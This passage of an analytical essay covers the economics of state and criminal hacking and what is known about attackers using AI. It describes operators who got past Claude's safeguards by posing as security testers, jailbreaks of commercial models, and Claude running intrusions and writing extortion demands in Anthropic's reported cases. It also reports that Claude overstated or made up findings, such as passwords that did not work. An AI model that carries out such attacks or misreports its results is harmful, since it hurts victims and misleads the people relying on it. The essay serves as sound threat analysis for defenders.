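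Failed attempts could explain much of the price. If an attempt costs $5,000 and one in five succeeds, i-Soon has to charge $25,000 per inbox to break even. An AI system that raised the success rate to two in five would cut the break-even price to $12,500, and at that price an agency with a fixed budget could buy access to twice as many inboxes.

Employees of i-Soon complained about low pay, which suggests that capable hackers were not very scarce in China. If they had been, competitors would presumably have hired i-Soon's staff away for more. But the staff may have been less skilled than the hackers who find new flaws, and patriotic or official pressure can also keep wages down.

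i-Soon did not always wait for orders. The Justice Department says it also carried out intrusions on its own initiative and then sold the stolen data, or tried to, to at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries in at least 31 provinces and municipalities. The Record quotes the department's complaint that this "largely indiscriminate approach" produced more victims and more stolen information, often of no interest to the Chinese government. i-Soon sold some of that information to others. So the agencies' needs didn't set an upper limit on the number of intrusions, and victims could suffer a break-in that no official had wanted.

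Working for a state did not protect i-Soon from a leak. Its employees told the Associated Press (2024) that the firm and the Chinese police were investigating the leak, and that managers had said it wouldn't affect business much and told staff to carry on as normal. After a similar leak, a criminal group would have to worry about arrests and partners leaving, but i-Soon's main customer was the government, which had little reason to arrest its supplier.

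### Two million emails and three weeks

Much of what i-Soon stole was useless to its customers, and useful material takes work to find. In the invented example of trade talks, 40 of the two million stolen emails matter. Suppose the talks start in three weeks and an analyst can read 60 emails an hour for 40 hours a week. The success rates in the table are also invented.

| Method | Emails that analysts must read | Important emails found | Analysts needed |
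|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 2,000,000 | 40 | 278 |
| Search for keywords | 100,000 | 20 | 14 |
| Let an AI system select | 20,000 | 36 | 3 |

With the AI system, three analysts could do work that would otherwise take 278, more than any spy service would assign to it. It is fairer to compare the AI system with the keyword search, because state hackers already had such tools. Malware News' *Lessons from the iSOON Leaks* describes a platform i-Soon built for the Chinese police. It could index terabytes of stolen email, extract text from attachments, and automatically translate messages from any language. Newer AI systems would mainly improve the selection of relevant messages, since they can recognise a negotiating position that contains none of the expected words.

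Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025) that attackers were almost certainly already using AI to process stolen data. In the AI-run espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025, the AI system sorted the data it stole by intelligence value. Neither source measures how much time this saved analysts or whether it improved their reports.

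An analyst still has to judge whether the selected emails are genuine. A ministry that suspects spies could plant a few false negotiating plans, and a good AI filter would select these first because they look so relevant. AI probably reduces the work of searching much more than the work of judging. But when searching takes little work, an intelligence service has a reason to steal far more email, and inboxes that weren't worth reading in 2024 may now be worth breaking into.

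### When one exploit serves many groups

China's record gives the strongest support to the view that technical supply limits state hacking. In early 2021 Chinese hackers exploited new flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server program. The security company ESET found at least ten espionage groups attacking servers through these flaws, and several had started before Microsoft released a fix. So many groups broke in through the same flaws so quickly that they must already have had enough staff to do so.

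A shared supplier may explain how several groups got the same exploit so early. Recorded Future's *Attributing I-SOON* links i-Soon to the state-sponsored groups RedAlpha, RedHotel and POISON CARP, and describes "digital quartermasters" that provide hacking capabilities to groups across China. If such a supplier finds twice as many useful flaws, every group it serves can attack more targets. AI that is very good at finding flaws would then considerably increase the number of Chinese intrusions. A single flaw had a similar effect for the ransomware group Akira in 2025.

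Smaller states may be short of skilled operators as well as exploits. Some can buy what they lack from firms like i-Soon, which train their customers and sell hacking methods. But a country that few suppliers will serve, or that distrusts foreign contractors, has to find and train its own people. AI could help such a country more than it helps China, if the country also has analysts and some idea of what it wants to know.

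Smeets's argument and the Chinese evidence are compatible, because they concern different stages of growth. A new command with twelve hackers and no targeting staff wouldn't get much from another exploit. China has many groups with staff, servers and customers, so another exploit leads to more break-ins almost immediately. Scholars have reached no consensus on the broader question of whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, though they lean towards attackers, according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025).

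### Volt Typhoon and the decision to attack

In February 2024 American agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese government, had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The victims included organisations in communications, energy, transport and water. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt American infrastructure during a crisis or war, because its choice of victims made little sense for ordinary espionage. Its hackers mostly used stolen accounts and the administration tools already on the victims' computers, which made them hard to tell apart from employees.

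Five years is about 15 times the median time that hackers went undetected in Mandiant's espionage cases. With a 0.3% daily risk of detection, hackers have good odds of staying hidden for the median period but only a 0.4% chance of staying hidden for five years. To get even odds over five years, they would have to cut the daily risk to about 0.04%.

But the agencies were describing the longest-lasting intrusions. If a group broke into 500 networks and faced the 0.3% risk in each, it could expect to still be in two of them after five years. Volt Typhoon may be exceptionally stealthy, or it may have broken into many networks and lost most of them. AI that made break-ins easier would help a group that relies on many break-ins, because it could replace lost access instead of protecting it so carefully.

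Holding this access does little immediate harm. Shutting down a city's water supply would reveal the intrusion, probably end it, and risk retaliation, so political leaders decide whether to do it. They could leave the access unused for decades.

In states with strong legal controls, hackers need approval for much less dramatic operations. Smeets describes how lawyers helped plan Operation Glowing Symphony, a 2016 American operation against the Islamic State's use of the internet. They helped specify whom to notify, what to check first and who had to authorise it. Lawyers and commanders often need long discussions before they understand a plan well enough to approve it. Malware that spreads by itself is particularly hard to review, since nobody can easily recall it.

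Permission clearly limits some states more than others. Whoever approved NotPetya either accepted that it might spread beyond Ukraine or didn't understand that it could. i-Soon often needed no prior approval for ordinary espionage. Governments normally keep their refusals to authorise attacks secret, so it is almost impossible to know how many there have been.

### Espionage, disruption and pre-positioning

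AI seems most likely to increase espionage. According to Lawfare's review of Smeets's book, states are very well organised for some kinds of spying but less advanced in working out how to use cyberattacks for military advantage. A well-organised spy service can make use of more break-ins, and AI helps it search what it steals. The extra intelligence may be less valuable than what it already had, because the service presumably attacked its most important targets first.

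How much AI helps with disruption depends on how precise the attack has to be. A government that wants to damage one centrifuge hall without being noticed needs knowledge that AI can only partly supply. A government that would accept another NotPetya needs much less of it. Volodymyr Styran, a Ukrainian security expert, told Maschmeyer that NotPetya was "technically simple", although he admired the idea of delivering it through the accounting program's updates. Russia could already build such malware, so its willingness to use it probably matters more than any further technical help. AI would help governments more if they are equally willing but lack hackers as good as Sandworm's.

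Pre-positioning, which means gaining access now for possible use in a later conflict, is the hardest state operation to judge from past harm. Suppose a state has access to 200 utilities, the chance that its leaders order an attack is 1% a year, and half of the attacks would work. The expected harm is one disrupted utility a year, but nothing would happen in most years, and then 100 utilities would fail at once. If AI helps the state gain access to 400 utilities instead, the expected harm doubles, unless its leaders become less willing to attack. For years, the only visible sign might be that defenders find more intruders who seem inactive.

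## Where attackers have used AI so far

Attackers have had access to capable chatbots since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so there is now some evidence of which steps they hand over to AI. The main sources seem to disagree. Academics who read criminal forums find a lot of talk about AI but few signs that it has changed hacking. An AI company that can see its users' requests has described intrusions in which its model did most of the technical work.

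### What forum members use AI for

Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. They looked for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" (Anthropic's AI model) and "vibe coding", which means describing a program in plain language and letting AI write it. They found 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 2025, used software to group them by topic, and read 3,203 of them. They later extended the data to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 threads.

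A small AI model selected 2,603 of the 3,203 threads after the researchers told it to look for vibe coding and hacking. About a fifth of these were irrelevant, and the selection missed uses of AI that were more common in the random samples. The selection therefore favoured technical uses, which makes it more significant that the researchers found so little successful hacking with AI.

Members had more success with schemes that already depended on volume. They filled websites with AI-generated articles to earn advertising money, ran social media accounts that looked human, and kept up conversations with the targets of romance scams. One scammer described answering people with a cloned voice, sending suspicious ones a photo with their name on it, and occasionally making a deepfake video call. Others used AI-generated images to pass identity checks when opening fake accounts.

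Sundriyal and colleagues cite FBI figures of more than 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025. Reported losses were over $893 million, roughly what ransomware groups received that year. However, victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI, and some of these frauds would have worked without it.

More output did not always bring the forum members more money. Website owners complained that Google's AI summaries were taking their visitors. Romance scammers said that some of their usual victims now talked to chatbots instead, and that the rest had become more suspicious. Suppose a spammer earns $5 a month from each of 100 pages. If he and his competitors all use AI to run 20 times as many pages, and each page then earns only 20 cents, his monthly income falls from $500 to $400 and everyone else has 20 times as much spam to search through.

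Hughes and colleagues conclude that AI has affected logistics and automation, by which they mostly mean bots and mass-produced messages, more than hacking. In the data up to December 2025, they found almost no discussion of AI agents that set up servers, run booters or handle cash-out, and no market for such services. In 2026, some members did discuss using agents for boring administrative and maintenance work. AI may therefore be starting to take over the chores that made booter operators quit, but there is little sign yet that it has helped their businesses grow.

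### Coding help for people who can already code

Forum members who could program used AI much as other programmers do, to explain error messages and write routine code. It helped beginners much less, because they couldn't tell which part of a faulty program to fix and could usually find a ready-made script anyway. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of a member using AI to discover a new vulnerability or meaningfully improve malware.

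Sellers also advertised "dark AI" chatbots that supposedly specialised in crime. The apparent developers of one later admitted that anyone could get the same results from ChatGPT with a well-known jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. From late 2024 members complained that jailbreaks for the main commercial models were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. The researchers think these obstacles make it harder to build a large criminal business on the models, though they don't stop a determined individual.

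In 2026 vibe coding became normal on the forums, mostly with Claude, although members still needed expertise to get anything useful. Many reported falling prices for programming work and a shortage of freelance jobs. Others complained that they couldn't make money from programs they had finished with AI. If programming had been the main limit on these people's incomes, cheaper programming should have raised them. But the evidence is complaints rather than measured prices, and it comes from small-time entrepreneurs, whose problems may differ from a ransomware gang's.

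AI's ability to write code could still help the gangs indirectly. Hughes and colleagues suggest that AI's most important effect on cybercrime may be to put skilled programmers out of work and push some of them into crime. That could ease a shortage of capable affiliates even if AI did no hacking. So far the forums show growing anxiety about jobs, but they don't show that laid-off programmers have joined gangs.

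The researchers also argue that if AI worked well for hacking, members would be selling tools and guides for it, but their own findings weaken this argument. When members asked for certain AI-driven bots, others told them to use the mainstream products, so a useful tool doesn't always create a criminal market. Discussion of automated article writing declined steadily, and the researchers think this may be because the methods worked and people had less to ask. A lack of discussion about AI hacking could have the same cause, so it is hard to interpret. The argument still has some merit, because members did resell AI accounts and advertise AI "skills" when there was demand.

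### How the Dread study measured its lags

Sundriyal and colleagues also used their six stages of fraud to measure where people on the forum Dread talk about AI. They searched for 32 AI-related terms, including ChatGPT, "deepfake" and the "dark AI" chatbot WormGPT, in 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from the nine communities, written between February 2018 and January 2026.

| Stage | Main subject | Posts and comments | Mentions of AI | Share |
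|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking and malware | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen cards and personal data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Methods of fraud | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Forged documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Defrauding banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | Laundering and cash-out | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

The hacking community produced 62% of the mentions, but a keyword search doesn't distinguish a joke about ChatGPT from working malware, so this figure doesn't necessarily contradict the Cambridge finding that AI has had little effect on hacking. Hughes and colleagues read such discussions and found that many were speculation, requests for free access or ordinary programming questions. None of the nine Dread communities is devoted to spam websites or romance scams, where the Cambridge researchers found AI in regular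 use.

Sundriyal and colleagues report that AI reached the execution stage 18 months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, and the extraction stage after 27 months. They dated each stage by the first post or comment in that stage that matched one of their terms, which was in May 2024 for execution and February 2025 for extraction. Each lag therefore depends on the date of a single message, and neither shows when somebody first used AI to defraud a bank or launder money.

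With only three mentions, the 18-month lag could easily be chance. If members of the banking community were equally likely to mention AI at any time in the 38 months from ChatGPT's release to January 2026, the first of three mentions would come after month 18 about 15% of the time. The 27-month extraction lag looks more convincing, because the first of five mentions would come that late only about 0.2% of the time. But all five are comments rather than opening posts and may belong to one conversation. If so, they count as one event, which would come that late 29% of the time.

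The small number of mentions is better evidence than the lags. The laundering community mentioned AI five times, compared with about 117 if it had discussed AI as often as the hacking community did, and about 11 at the rate of the stolen-data communities. Launderers therefore talk about AI much less than hackers do, but only somewhat less than people who trade stolen cards.

Posts about laundering get more replies than any others, with a median of four comments. Sundriyal and colleagues suggest that launderers need advice specific to their case, and they expect laundering to be the first stage where these communities make substantial operational use of AI, if they ever do. That seems plausible, but a launderer who gets a good answer from a chatbot has no reason to ask the forum, so the change might show up as fewer laundering questions rather than more talk about AI.

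### An extortionist with 17 victims

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs programs, to attack at least 17 organisations in about a month. The victims included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords, moved through networks and disguised malware as Microsoft software. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data instead of encrypting the victims' files.

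Claude also did work that hacking puzzles don't cover. It analysed victims' financial records to decide how much to demand, then wrote ransom notes that quoted figures from those records and threatened trouble with regulators. It drew up "profit plans" that compared blackmailing the organisation with selling its data or blackmailing individuals named in the files. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in bitcoin, though another passage says some exceeded $500,000. The criminal apparently worked in Russian, so Claude may also have done the translating.

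Anthropic doesn't report any payments, bargaining after the first demand, or money laundering. At the 15% payment rate that Coveware found for data theft alone, two or three of the 17 victims would have paid. If they paid in full, the criminal would have collected between $190,000 and $1.3 million. He may well have earned less, because victims had no evidence that he kept his promises.

It is less clear how much the criminal did himself. The August report says Claude made both tactical and strategic decisions. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. In November, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described the humans in the same case as "very much in the loop". Both descriptions can be true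 if Claude carried out each step while a person kept telling it what to do next.

One person apparently did what would normally take a team. That may matter as much as the speed of the hacking, because a lone attacker doesn't have to recruit affiliates or worry that a partner will keep the ransom. Lone attackers still have to launder the money and persuade victims to trust them.

### Thirty espionage targets and a few approvals

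In November, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Its operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

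People kept more of the important decisions in the espionage campaign than in the extortion campaign, as far as Anthropic's accounts show.

| Step | Extortion campaign | Espionage campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing victims | Claude scanned for weak systems, following the criminal's priorities | People |
| Breaking in | Claude | Claude, after a person approved |
| Moving through the network | Claude | Claude, after a person approved the use of stolen passwords |
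| Deciding which data to take | Claude | People, after Claude had sorted it |
| Setting and writing the demand | Claude | No demand |
| Bargaining and laundering | Not described | Not needed |
| Keeping access afterwards | Not described | Apparently other teams |

In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work and approving the attack. If a person needs ten minutes for each hour of Claude's work, one operator can supervise six targets at once, and five operators can supervise all 30.

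These times may not include all the checking. Anthropic says that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, claiming to have passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as an important discovery. If checking such claims takes another 20 minutes per hour, an operator can supervise only two targets, and the group needs 15 operators. More reliable models could therefore increase the number of attacks even if they were no better at breaking in.

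The campaign is good evidence that AI let the same people attack more targets, but weak evidence that it raised their chance of success. If "a handful" means four or five, about 15% of the attacks succeeded, and Anthropic gives no figure for human hackers against the same targets. Hughes and colleagues cite critics who pointed to the high failure rate and doubted that the efficiency gains made much difference. A high failure rate is tolerable when each failure takes up a few minutes of an operator's time, but it would be a bigger problem for a spy service that needs one particular minister's emails.

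The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source hacking tools and put its own effort into connecting them to Claude. It seems to have passed its access to other teams once it had the intelligence it wanted. That fits the pattern of Chinese espionage groups that already have the staff and customers to use more break-ins.

Anthropic's August report describes an earlier nine-month Chinese campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural systems. The operators used Claude for 12 of the 14 ATT&CK tactics that existed then, mostly for advice and programming. In the activity Anthropic was able to detect, the move from this kind of use to that seen in GTG-1002 took only a few months.

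Anthropic is the only source for most of this. It can see what people ask Claude to do, but much less of what happens afterwards, and it does not name the victims. The ransom notes it published are simulations, so outsiders can't judge how persuasive the real ones were. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. An AI company may have a similar incentive, since such cases show how capable its models are and how well it catches abuse. It also has some reason to play down misuse of its own product, so it is hard to tell which way its accounts are biased.

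### People who depend on AI

Two other cases from August 2025 contradict the finding that beginners gain little from AI. Anthropic describes a British seller who offered ransomware for $400 to $1,200 but apparently couldn't program its encryption or fix its faults without Claude. He had advertised since January 2025 on forums including Dread, the site that Sundriyal and colleagues studied. A seller has little reason to tell customers that a chatbot wrote his product, so a search for AI terms could easily miss him.

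This shows that AI can get a beginner as far as selling malware, but Anthropic doesn't say how many people bought it or whether they attacked anyone. The cheapest package, at $400, would cost an affiliate far less than the $19,000 fee on one of The Gentlemen's ransoms, but the affiliate would have to do without the group's brand, leak site and help with access. Malware was already plentiful, so one more supplier probably makes little difference to the number of attacks.

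The other case comes closer to showing that AI relieved a bottleneck. North Korea places IT workers in Western technology companies under false identities and takes their wages. These workers used to need years of training at elite universities, which limited how many the government could place. According to Anthropic, the workers it found couldn't write basic code or a professional email without Claude, yet they passed interviews and kept their jobs. About 61% of their Claude use was for the visible parts of websites and apps, 26% for other programming, 10% for interview preparation and 3% for server software.

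The North Korean workers needed technical skill and convincing English, and AI supplied both. If training had limited how many could hold such jobs, their number should have grown quickly once AI could replace it. Anthropic gives no before-and-after figures, so the claim that training was the limit is plausible but unproven. The North Korean government also still needs false identities and ways to collect the wages.

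Outside the extortion case, there is less evidence of attackers using AI to research victims. A member of a Russian-speaking forum used Claude to analyze data from infected computers and profile their owners by the websites they visited. Anthropic sees this as a way to decide which victims to pursue. In Herley's model, cheap sorting of this kind would make more victims profitable, but Anthropic does not report what the member earned from it.

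### Banned accounts and the 2026 cases

The largest set of cases also seems to contradict the forum studies. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that 67.3% of them, about 560, used AI for offensive tooling such as malware. This appears to show that attackers mainly want technical help.

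But these accounts broke the rules on cyber activity, so technical misuse was bound to be common among them. Requests for malware are also easier to spot than a request to translate a polite email that is part of a ransom negotiation. Suppose 300 criminals use an AI system to write malware and 700 use it to write to victims. If the company catches half of the first group and 5% of the second, it bans 150 people who wrote malware and 35 who wrote to victims. Malware then accounts for 81% of the bans but only 30% of the criminal use.

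Anthropic also concludes that orchestration, the ability to get AI to work through a long operation, now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. The GTG-1002 operators fit this description, since they built a system around ordinary tools. But orchestration is a different skill from negotiating or finding a launderer, and someone good at one may not be good at the others.

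Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* links the cases to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. According to CyberScoop, they include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, breaches by people affiliated with the hacking group ShinyHunters, and an "exploit foundry" run by Chinese undergraduates. CyberScoop says that, according to the report, AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers had over lone criminals.

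The undergraduates are the hardest case to reconcile with the Cambridge study, in which Hughes and colleagues found no credible sign of forum members using AI to discover vulnerabilities. But students who write exploits may have nothing to do with those forums. Hughes and colleagues say that the real innovation could be happening in other communities, and that open forums give little insight into closed groups and larger attackers. Their finding about ordinary forum members can be correct even if a few outsiders are doing much more with AI.

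In a story carried by WDBO, Anthropic says that its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. The cases are therefore poor evidence of how many attackers use AI this way, but better evidence of what a capable attacker could do with the models available at the time. A small number of such attackers could cause a large share of the harm.

Most of this evidence is also older than the strongest models of 2026. The Dread data end in January, the Cambridge data in July and Anthropic's latest cases in August. If the Dread lags are real and apply to newer models, a model released in September 2026 would first come up among bank fraudsters in March 2028 and among launderers in December 2028. In that case, forum researchers could see its effect on hacking long before its effect on cash-out.
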